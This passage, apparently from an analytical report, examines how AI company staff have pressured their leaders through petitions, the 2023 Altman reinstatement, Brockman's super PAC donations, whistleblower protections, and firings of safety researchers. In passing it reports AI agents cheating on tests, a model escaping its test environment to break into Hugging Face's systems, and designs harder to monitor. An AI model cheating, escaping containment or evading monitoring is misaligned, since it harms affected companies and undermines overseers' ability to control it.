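
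OpenAI also weakened the accusation somewhat. Four days before the petition, it had joined NVIDIA, Meta and Microsoft in signing a letter defending open-weight models, which a company trying to shut out open competitors would be unlikely to do. Anthropic had not signed that letter. It later said that it had never advocated a ban on such models, though Amodei wanted a crackdown on companies that train their models on a competitor's outputs. The suspicion of self-interest therefore fits Anthropic somewhat better than OpenAI.

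### What the government has done since

By the time of the petition, the Trump administration had slowed the release of some models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. But officials made these decisions case by case, with few published rules. The signers wanted the government to prepare an international system in advance, a much larger project that needs the cooperation of other countries, most obviously China.

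The main federal response so far is the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September, whose reported terms do not include the international tools that the petition's signers had asked for. Meta and xAI both signed the accord, although Zuckerberg had argued against the petition's reasoning and xAI's staff were conspicuously absent from its signers. The accord was evidently acceptable to companies that did not want to be slowed down.

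It is also hard to separate the petition's influence from that of the summer's safety failures. On 3 September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) that recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies "should serve as a warning shot to us all". Lawmakers who had read those reports could see there was a problem without a petition from 1,000 employees. The petition's particular contribution was probably to show that people inside competing companies would accept limits if everyone faced them, which officials might otherwise have doubted.

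### Writing to an employer and writing to a government

When employees ask their own company for something, it can usually agree at once, and outsiders can often see whether it has. But signing is riskier, because the signers are criticising the people who decide their pay and promotion. Only one of the five current employees who signed *A Right to Warn* used his name, whereas 867 of the first 1,134 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, about three-quarters, used theirs. Their leaders had signed too, which must explain some of the difference, although people can have other reasons for staying anonymous, such as avoiding online abuse.

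A company can endorse a letter to the government without changing what it does, and if the government does nothing, the company can say that it tried. This makes it easier to collect many signatures, but it makes the letter weaker evidence about whether employees can get their leaders to do something they would rather not do. The SB 1047 statement also concerned government action, but it put more pressure on employers because the bill would have bound companies that were lobbying against it.

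None of the three groups asked a company to adopt a particular capability threshold or to keep one it was about to weaken. Five months before *Pacing the Frontier*, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did, and the employees who signed did not ask the company to restore the promise. One of those employees, Jacob Coxon, was on the same list of signatories as Amodei and resigned six weeks later.

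## When have staff overruled their own leaders?

OpenAI employees have twice prevailed over their leaders, in disputes that were unusually well reported. In November 2023, staff forced the board to reinstate Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. In 2026, staff objected to the political donations of Greg Brockman, the company's president, who then stopped giving. Staff had far more power in 2023, and they used it against the directors whom many outsiders saw as the more cautious side.

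### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, including its for-profit arm. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying it "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI". Brockman and a senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, resigned the same day. Hundreds of employees sided with Altman over the weekend (Abrams and Williams, 2023, *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership*).

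By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted to leave. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, changed sides and expressed deep regret.

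Altman returned on 22 November, five days after his dismissal. Two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. A third, Adam D'Angelo, kept his, so the employees did not get everything they asked for.

Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the crisis and that Nadella's guarantee forced the board to act. Zafar, in *OpenAI's Employees Saved Sam Altman & Secured His Return Says Report*, relays a similar account from the New York Times. Investors also wanted Altman back. Neither they nor the employees could vote on the non-profit's directors, but the employees could quit, which would have left the directors with almost nothing to govern.

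Where the employees planned to go probably mattered as much as how many would leave. They planned to join Microsoft, where they would have continued the same work without a non-profit board overseeing it. If the directors had held out, they would have lost their oversight without slowing the work. If 700 people had instead threatened to give up AI research altogether, a board worried about the technology might have let them.

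Nobody knows how many would really have moved, because the board gave in before they had to.

### Why so many employees signed

Many employees were loyal to Altman, who had led the company through the success of ChatGPT. They also distrusted the board, which had removed him without giving them a specific reason. Toner had reportedly told executives that the company's collapse could be consistent with its mission, and many employees took this as proof that the directors were reckless.

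Employees also had a financial reason. They were about to get a chance to sell some of their shares, and the sale probably would not have gone ahead if the company had collapsed. After Altman returned, OpenAI gave them an extra month to decide whether to take part.

Each of these motives gave employees a reason to sign, so the letter isn't enough to tell which mattered most. Comparing employees who had shares to sell with recent recruits who had none would help. The number of signatures may also overstate how strongly people felt. Anyone who holds out is conspicuous once most of a team has signed, so even an employee who privately agreed with the board had good reason to sign.

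### The directors' account

The directors explained themselves much more fully in the spring of 2026, when Toner and McCauley testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner traced the dismissal to a conversation in which Sutskever raised serious concerns about Altman. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, she said the cause was a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty and candour, rather than any single act. She also testified that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because the board was used to knowing little.

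McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". They had also heard that other people at the company were copying his dishonesty. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she testified they doubted whether the non-profit board was really overseeing the for-profit arm, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. After the dismissal, she said, directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". That part is hearsay, but if it is true, the two executives helped cause a revolt they stood to gain from.

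Toner and McCauley had an interest in justifying a decision that cost them their seats, but senior employees supported parts of their account. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. Sutskever said he had been considering his concerns for about a year before Altman's dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He and Dario Amodei had also compiled memos about Altman's conduct. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes The New Yorker's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

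Staff were therefore involved on both sides. A few senior employees complained to the board, which acted, and hundreds of others then forced it to reverse its decision by threatening to leave. Hirschman's terms for these two kinds of pressure are "voice" and "exit".

The directors accused Altman of dishonesty, not of releasing a dangerous model, and employees had heard little of the evidence, so their support for him was not simply a vote against safety. But the directors thought his honesty affected safety, since they could not supervise the development of powerful AI if the chief executive misled them about it.

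The framework OpenAI published a month later gave the board the power to reverse Altman's release decisions, and the outcome also affects how effective that power can be. Every director now knew that employees could undo a board decision within a week. If the board blocked a release that both the chief executive and most of the staff wanted, it might face the same threat again, but it would be much harder to ignore if the staff supported it.

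### Brockman and Leading the Future

In the 2026 dispute, the employees who objected wanted stricter rules for AI. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if it does not coordinate that spending with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing from Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million, a combined $25 million of the $50 million that the group said they would give.

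Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and was running for Congress. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that the group spent about $8.2 million against him. The group denies opposing all regulation and says it supports federal rules that would not stifle innovation.

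At a meeting in May 2026, OpenAI employees questioned Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, about the company's links to Leading the Future. One employee told the news site Transformer that the meeting was tense. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that staff were also unhappy about OpenAI's own lobbying, especially its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. OpenAI stopped supporting that bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315.

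On 1 June, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that Brockman had donated in a personal capacity, that the company neither directed the group nor had visibility into its operations, and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It also criticised political groups that hide whom they represent. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of the statement that day, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026).

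Some of the critics welcomed the statement. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, was among them, and said he disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, pointed out that staff could now show the statement to people working in Congress.

The statement did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up the group. OpenAI says he is no longer involved. The head of Build American AI, a non-profit affiliated with the super PAC, had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his funders, and later that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. The non-profit's head may have meant Brockman when he named OpenAI, but his remark suggests that people working with the group did not distinguish Brockman from his company as clearly as the statement did.

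Garrison Lovely, who wrote the Semafor article, was more suspicious in his newsletter, Obsolete. He argued that OpenAI's leaders had distanced the company from the group's tactics mainly to satisfy employees. He quoted Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, who said that congressional offices routinely attributed the super PAC's wishes to OpenAI. If Lovely is right, staff pressure led the company to make a public statement but did little to change how lawmakers understood its position.

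### Why Brockman stopped giving

The dates help to show how much of Brockman's decision staff can claim:

- In February 2026 Leading the Future told the New York Times that the couple's second $25 million would arrive by the end of March. It did not.
- In May employees confronted Lehane, and Brockman told an interviewer that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions.
- On 1 June OpenAI published its statement.
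- About ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time".
- In mid-July WIRED reported that OpenAI employees were funding a rival super PAC.
- On 30 September the New York Times revealed that Brockman had not made the second donation.

Brockman's Slack message is the best evidence for staff influence. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, quotes him saying he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He wanted to placate the colleagues he was writing to, so he may have exaggerated their effect on him. But the message was internal and he never announced the decision publicly, which makes it more believable than a press release. The rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, attributed his decision to pressure from inside and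 outside OpenAI, though it had an interest in claiming a victory.

The missed payment supports the other account, in which Brockman already had his own doubts, because the money was overdue by April, before the meeting with Lehane. He could have been late for an ordinary reason, such as needing to sell shares, or employees could have complained to him privately in the winter. Still, he seems to have been hesitating before the best-documented protest. He also told staff that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship", which suggests that he wanted the group to change course and had not simply tired of the complaints.

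*OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) stresses the public backlash. More than 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party to reject the group's money, and voters were turning against AI and data centres. However, Brockman announced his decision to staff in June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July and the campaign workers wrote their letter in September, so neither event can explain it. They could have discouraged him from reversing it, since he had only ruled out giving more "at this time". Earlier bad publicity may well have influenced him too. In May a journalist revealed that Build American AI was paying for influencers to spread warnings about Chinese AI.

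Staff very likely helped turn a delay into a decision, but "forced" in Lovely's headline is too strong for the evidence. The decision also did limited damage to the super PAC, which had raised $75.8 million by the end of June and still had Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million. Another $25 million would have increased its funds by about a third.

The group did soften its position on some laws in the same period. It endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against the man who co-wrote it. Build American AI supported SB 315 on 28 May, though according to Gizmodo it objected to the bill's requirement for outside audits of the most advanced models. These changes followed OpenAI's move towards stricter rules, so employees may have influenced the group indirectly by pressing their employer.

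### Staff money in politics

Seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who want tighter rules for leading AI companies. One of them, the research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000. He told WIRED that his four years of safety research could go to waste unless rules held private companies accountable. Three researchers, Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, gave $5,000 each.

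Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, used federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 to compare employees' donations with those of their leaders. Its count for Guardrails Alliance is slightly lower because some gifts had not yet appeared in the filings. The super PAC Dream NYC supported Bores, and another, Public First, backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. Scott Wiener, the California senator behind SB 1047, was also running for Congress.

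| Donations | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's gift to an AI-focused super PAC | Brockman and his wife: $25 million to Leading the Future | Amodei: $1 million to Public First |
| Staff gifts to super PACs that favour regulation | $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance (two people); $200,000 to Dream NYC (one person) | $2.2 million to Public First (five people); $790,000 to Dream NYC (one person) |
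| Staff gifts to Bores's campaign | $86,000 (16 people) | $254,000 (45 people) |
| Staff gifts to Wiener's campaign | $93,000 (17 people) | About $200,000 (34 people) |

Anthropic's employees gave much more, but they supported the same causes as Amodei, so their donations put little pressure on him. OpenAI's donors were openly working against their president, but they were a small and unusual group. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that many of OpenAI's largest campaign donors worked in safety-related areas. It also suggested that effective altruism and very high pay help explain why staff at both companies give so much.

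Donations from a few rich employees can matter a great deal to a small organisation. The $205,000 in the filings was more than a quarter of what Guardrails Alliance had raised by the end of June. At Google DeepMind, one software engineer gave $250,000 of the roughly $320,000 that employees donated to federal races. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave Public First more than $2 million.

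Even so, OpenAI's employees probably had more influence through complaints than through donations. Brockman's unpaid $25 million to Leading the Future is about 116 times what they gave its rival, Guardrails Alliance. If their complaints made him even 1% less likely to pay it, they kept an expected $250,000 from Leading the Future, more than they donated to Guardrails Alliance. Donations also failed to win the race the donors cared about most. Groups that favoured safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting Bores, over twice what Leading the Future spent opposing him, but he narrowly lost.

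The gifts may have had more effect inside the company, because they showed that some employees would support the complaint under their own names and with their own savings. But they cannot have started Brockman's retreat, because he was already late with his payment and had told staff of his decision a month before WIRED's report.

### Numbers and somewhere to go

About nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the 2023 letter. Microsoft had promised to hire them all, which removed most of the usual risk of resigning. Someone who leaves alone gives up colleagues, unfinished research and perhaps shares, but these employees expected to move and keep working together. Anyone who stayed risked being left in an almost empty company.

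The employees who objected to Brockman's donations had no such majority and do not seem to have threatened to resign together. They still had some leverage, because Anthropic was hiring and far more engineers had been moving there from OpenAI than the other way. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told Mission Local that such workers have considerable power in the labour market because they are hard to replace. But the objecting employees won much less than the 2023 signers: a public statement, an end to one man's donations and perhaps a change in the company's lobbying.

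Leaders may also give way before employees complain. Lovely believes OpenAI was fairly open about the Hugging Face attack because hiding it would have turned staff against the company. This is plausible, but he offers no internal document to support it, and a company might disclose such an attack for legal reasons or because the victim already knew.

Neither dispute was about the text of a catastrophic-risk framework, such as a new capability threshold or a firmer rule for halting development. Staff would also find it harder to organise a revolt over such a change. In 2023 every employee could understand the request to bring Altman back, and many stood to lose money if the board refused. A change to a threshold is technical, and a stricter one might delay a product and reduce the value of employees' shares. Even if all of OpenAI's roughly 200 safety staff threatened to leave over it, they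 would be a small minority and would need many engineers from other teams to join them. Those engineers would first have to hear about the change, and in 2023 most employees took sides after hearing far more from Altman's supporters than from the board.

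## What allows staff to speak, and what silences them?

Employees can only object to a decision they know about, and often only a few safety staff know what a company's tests have found. Their contracts limit what they can tell anyone else, and they can lose their jobs and a great deal of money if they break those limits. Companies and legislators have loosened some of these constraints since 2024, but the new protections mainly cover people who report to a government or to the company itself, and offer much less to someone who talks to a journalist or an outside researcher.

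### Secrets, shares and visas

OpenAI (2026) distinguishes between raising a concern and revealing a trade secret. Its confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure, and it cites national security as one reason. That reason has some force, because most frameworks promise to protect model weights, which is harder for a company that leaks easily. But details make a warning more believable, and a researcher who cannot describe a test result will usually sound vague, as critics said the Right to Warn signers did.

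Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and that dismissal could cost them lucrative future payouts. Shares usually vest, or become the employee's own, over several years, so someone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private, because employees often have to wait for a sale that the company arranges. A former employee with valuable shares left to sell may therefore still want to stay on good terms with the company.

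Foreign researchers who lose their jobs may also lose the right to stay in the country. This probably worries junior staff more than it worries well-known researchers, whom a competitor would hire quickly.

### OpenAI's exit contracts

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, to keep their vested equity, which was pay for work they had already done. Senator Warren's office (2024) noted that the restriction lasted for life and that anyone who broke it would lose all of that equity.

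Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he was risking at nearly $2 million. Vox revealed the contracts in mid-May, and on 18 May Altman promised to change them. Within a week OpenAI sent a memo releasing former employees from the agreements. It later told senators that it had voided the clauses for all current and former employees, and that it had sent a follow-up message and updated its documents in July.

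This is one of the clearest cases of OpenAI giving way to a staff objection. The change removed a real financial threat and came within days of the complaint becoming public. But the publicity probably mattered more than Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, since the company could have gone without his signature and left everyone else's contract unchanged.

Because of the contracts, former employees who had fought their leaders over the 2023 text of OpenAI's framework would also have had a strong financial reason to keep quiet about it until May 2024. The lack of such stories from that period is therefore weak evidence that everyone agreed. The continued lack of them is better evidence, because people have been freer to talk since then.

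In July 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive payments that Congress intended as rewards for whistleblowers. According to Transformer, OpenAI said it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. OpenAI published its internal reporting policy that October.

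### Dangers that break no law

The Right to Warn signers were largely correct that US whistleblower laws leave out dangers that are not illegal. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. One federal statute protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it does not cover workers at private companies. They must rely on laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing and on state laws, which vary widely.

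Suppose an OpenAI employee had realised before the Hugging Face breach that the model might escape its test environment, and had warned a government agency. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, think it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. A cautious employee will probably keep quiet if even a lawyer cannot say whether the law protects them.

Employees can sometimes report a safety concern under an existing law. For example, if a company told investors that it followed its framework when it did not, an employee might be able to report this as a financial irregularity. But the employee's legal protection can depend on where they report it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that Koch founded to support people inside AI companies, warns about the Supreme Court's Digital Realty ruling in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns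 Policy* (2026). Under that ruling, the anti-retaliation rules in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, do not protect someone who complains inside the company but not to the SEC.

AIWI also suggests that reporting internally may be riskier than reporting externally, citing research in which more than nine in ten corporate retaliation cases under federal law involved people who had reported internally. That figure alone cannot show this, because most people report internally first. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites an SEC report that three-quarters of whistleblower award recipients had first tried to solve the problem inside their organisation. If nine in ten whistleblowers reported internally first, they would make up about nine in ten retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky.

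### What the new laws cover

California's SB 53 protects some AI workers who warn about dangers that are not illegal. The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies. Developers with high revenue face stricter rules.

The table compares SB 53 with European Union law and a federal bill that Congress had not passed by August 2026.

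| Rule | Who it protects | What they can report | Who they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for dealing with critical safety risks | Breaches of the law, and risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage | The company, or authorities such as the state attorney general |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Current and former employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Possible breaches of EU law | The company or authorities, and the public in limited cases |
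| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | AI workers | Breaches of the law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security | Their employer, Congress or the Justice Department |

SB 53 defines employees more narrowly than SB 1047 did, as Transformer notes. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. A researcher like Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, might not qualify for protection. The law also sets a high threshold for harm, so someone who had predicted exactly what happened at Hugging Face would probably have needed to argue that something far worse could follow to be protected.

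However, SB 53 also closes part of the gap by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks. An employee who sees the company ignoring its framework can report a breach of the law without having to prove that a catastrophe is likely. This gives safety staff a new reason to care about the wording. If a framework firmly promises to stop development at a certain threshold, employees can report a company that carries on, but they have much less to report if the company has removed the promise or said only that it "may" stop.

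EU law works in a similar way. According to METR (2026), the AI Act's safety rules bind companies that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model for release in the EU, which is a tenth of California's threshold. METR says enforcement was due to begin in August 2026, and Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections* gives the same month for the start of the act's whistleblower protections. The EU launched a secure reporting tool in late 2025.

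The EU directive can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. This is close to what the Right to Warn signers asked for. But the directive offers little to a researcher in San Francisco, where OpenAI, Anthropic and many of their employees are based.

State whistleblower laws generally protect only people who report legal violations, but Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as an exception. An employee there may therefore have had some protection when warning about a lawful but dangerous model even before the RAISE Act.

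Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the federal bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), in May 2025. Workers who suffered retaliation would be able to get their jobs back and receive double the back pay they were owed, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which still listed the bill as being in committee in June 2026. That month the bill's lead sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress has to pass the defence bill.

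The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups outside Congress wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the committee responsible for it. But The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic later publicly supported SB 53, so it evidently does not object to all such laws.

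### The companies' own reporting policies

OpenAI was the first leading AI company to publish an internal whistleblowing policy. Anthropic later published one too, but according to AIWI it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's policies on other misconduct are not public. In January 2026, AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published nothing comparable.

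*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, scored the quality of companies' whistleblowing policies in November 2025. Individual items scored up to 10.

| Company | Public policy by January 2026 | Average score, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No | 4.9 (for Google) |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its framework | 4.7 |
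| Meta | No | 2.2 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 |

Google's score shows that a company can have a relatively good policy without publishing it. The scores predate OpenAI's revised policy, and Anthropic scored zero on policy accessibility, so both companies might score higher now.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) specifically invites employees to report breaches of the Preparedness Framework, anonymously if they wish. The compliance team can pass a concern on to senior leaders, the internal advisory group or the board's safety committee. Staff can also contact outside authorities without telling the company first. But the compliance team may decide that the right people have already considered the question, and the policy does not treat the team's review as a formal investigation.

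AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, although OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received them. AIWI also found that the policy omitted several commitments required by SB 53, such as monthly updates for whistleblowers and a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. The bigger weakness is that a company's promise not to retaliate may be unenforceable in court, because at-will contracts usually let employers decide whom to dismiss.

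OpenAI's policy also lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct. An employee can therefore take a document to Congress to raise a concern, but may break the rules by giving it to a non-profit that tests AI models. Such organisations have much of the expertise on dangerous models, and safety researchers routinely work with them.

### Dismissals at OpenAI

Longterm Wiki lists OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 among the key whistleblowing cases in AI. But a dismissal is retaliation only if the company dismissed the person for raising a warning, which is usually hard to prove. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with its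 decision. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she denied the accusation.

The best-documented case came that autumn, when the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays the newspaper's report that they had allegedly shared confidential company information with an outside AI safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's accusation that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broke its trust.

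The researchers replied on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts. They gave different accounts of what had happened to them:

- Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
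- Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. She said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. It had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.
- Mikita Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable, partly by preserving written reasoning that people can check. He said he had coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

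All three denied being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their own work.

Their letter made three recommendations. OpenAI should keep Altman's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to limit METR's work. It should not go ahead with changes that make its most advanced models harder to monitor. Finally, it should publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns, and set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations.

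OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day, saying that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

The main disagreement is about whether the rules were clear. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the investigation, which was unlike anything it had done before. This helps their defence, but it also suggests that Korbak may not have had explicit permission for everything he shared. OpenAI already had a general rule against unauthorised disclosures, but that does not show what it had authorised METR's main contact to say. Korbak's messages and any approvals from his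 managers would be much better evidence than either side's public statements.

OpenAI may have had good reasons to dismiss the three employees, since carelessly sharing secrets can help a competitor or a foreign government even if the recipient has good intentions. But the company was also under pressure over its safety record. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the New York Times report about executives ignoring safety warnings came out on 29 September, two days before news of the dismissals. Neither the risk from leaks nor the pressure on the company shows why OpenAI dismissed these three people.

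### Whether dismissals silence other employees

A dismissal could frighten other employees even if OpenAI had good reasons for it. Suppose a researcher would lose $2 million in unvested shares if dismissed, and thinks that sharing a concern with an outside expert carries a 2% chance of dismissal. The expected cost of sharing it is $40,000. If the researcher then sees three colleagues lose their jobs and, without anyone having made a threat, raises the estimate to 10%, the expected cost rises to $200,000.

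How widely the fear spreads depends on what the remaining staff know. If OpenAI had announced that someone had sent a secret file to an outsider without permission, others could avoid doing the same and keep talking to METR. Without such an explanation, they may avoid outside organisations altogether. A company may have legal or privacy reasons for not explaining a dismissal in public, but it can still tell its staff exactly what they may share. The researchers' third recommendation would therefore help even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them.

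Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers at OpenAI are now afraid to speak. They may well know, since they probably still have friends there, but they also have an interest in presenting their dismissals as harmful to safety. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes their claim that it punished them for being outspoken.

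Some independent evidence suggests that AI employees fear reporting problems, but it predates these dismissals. In AIWI's anonymous survey, one person said that even asking about the company's whistleblowing procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". In interviews, AIWI also found that many employees did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. Worried employees may have been more likely to take part, so these answers show that the fear exists but not how common it is.

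Earlier dismissals did not silence everyone at OpenAI. After the company dismissed its safety executive in January 2026, employees confronted Chris Lehane about political spending in May, and by October, according to Korbak and colleagues, 394 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But both concerned politics and public policy, which employees could discuss without revealing secrets. The October dismissals seem more likely to discourage researchers from sharing technical findings with outsiders, and it would be hard for anyone else to notice if those private conversations became less common.

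Figures from the companies' reporting channels would help a little. In August 2024 Senator Warren's office asked OpenAI how many reports its anonymous hotline had received, how many had reached the board and whether the company had penalised anyone who used it. AIWI rated six AI companies and found that none published such results. Even with monthly figures, a fall after October could mean that staff were afraid or that they had fewer problems to report, and a rise could mean that people who once spoke openly now preferred anonymity.

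## Did the commitments hold once they became costly?

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, and Anthropic loosened its own in February 2026. There seems to be no public record of employees organising against either change, though staff with enough influence to bring about a framework should also be able to stop their leaders from weakening it. An employee led Anthropic's revision. OpenAI tightened its rules a great deal in the second half of 2026, but only after its models had broken into another company's systems.

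### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

The April 2025 framework still requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of any model that reaches the Critical level, which covers the most dangerous models, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But the revision also introduced an exception under which OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

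If a rival releases a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, a terrorist can use that model, so OpenAI adds little danger by relaxing the filters on its own model. But every other company can make the same argument. If five companies each keep their safeguards slightly better than the worst in the industry, all five can claim to be adding little risk, while protection across the industry falls close to the level of the least careful company.

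OpenAI attributed the revision as a whole to its faster releases, which called for quicker tests, and to the growing number of companies building advanced models. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause on rivals and cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews.

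There is little evidence that staff objected. The week before, 12 former employees had filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit arguing that OpenAI's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners on safety. They were worried about the same commercial pressure, but they had already left the company and were opposing a different change.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

According to GovAI, Anthropic once described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic later dropped that language, but it had begun loosening other parts of the policy well before then. In October 2024 it extended the maximum gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also downgraded autonomous replication, which ARC Evals had helped it test for, from a threshold that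 triggered stricter safeguards to a checkpoint that triggered more testing. Anthropic had decided that the level of ability it first chose as the threshold did not require the stricter safeguards.

The exceptions for competitors also grew from one version to the next. The table sets them beside OpenAI's clause.

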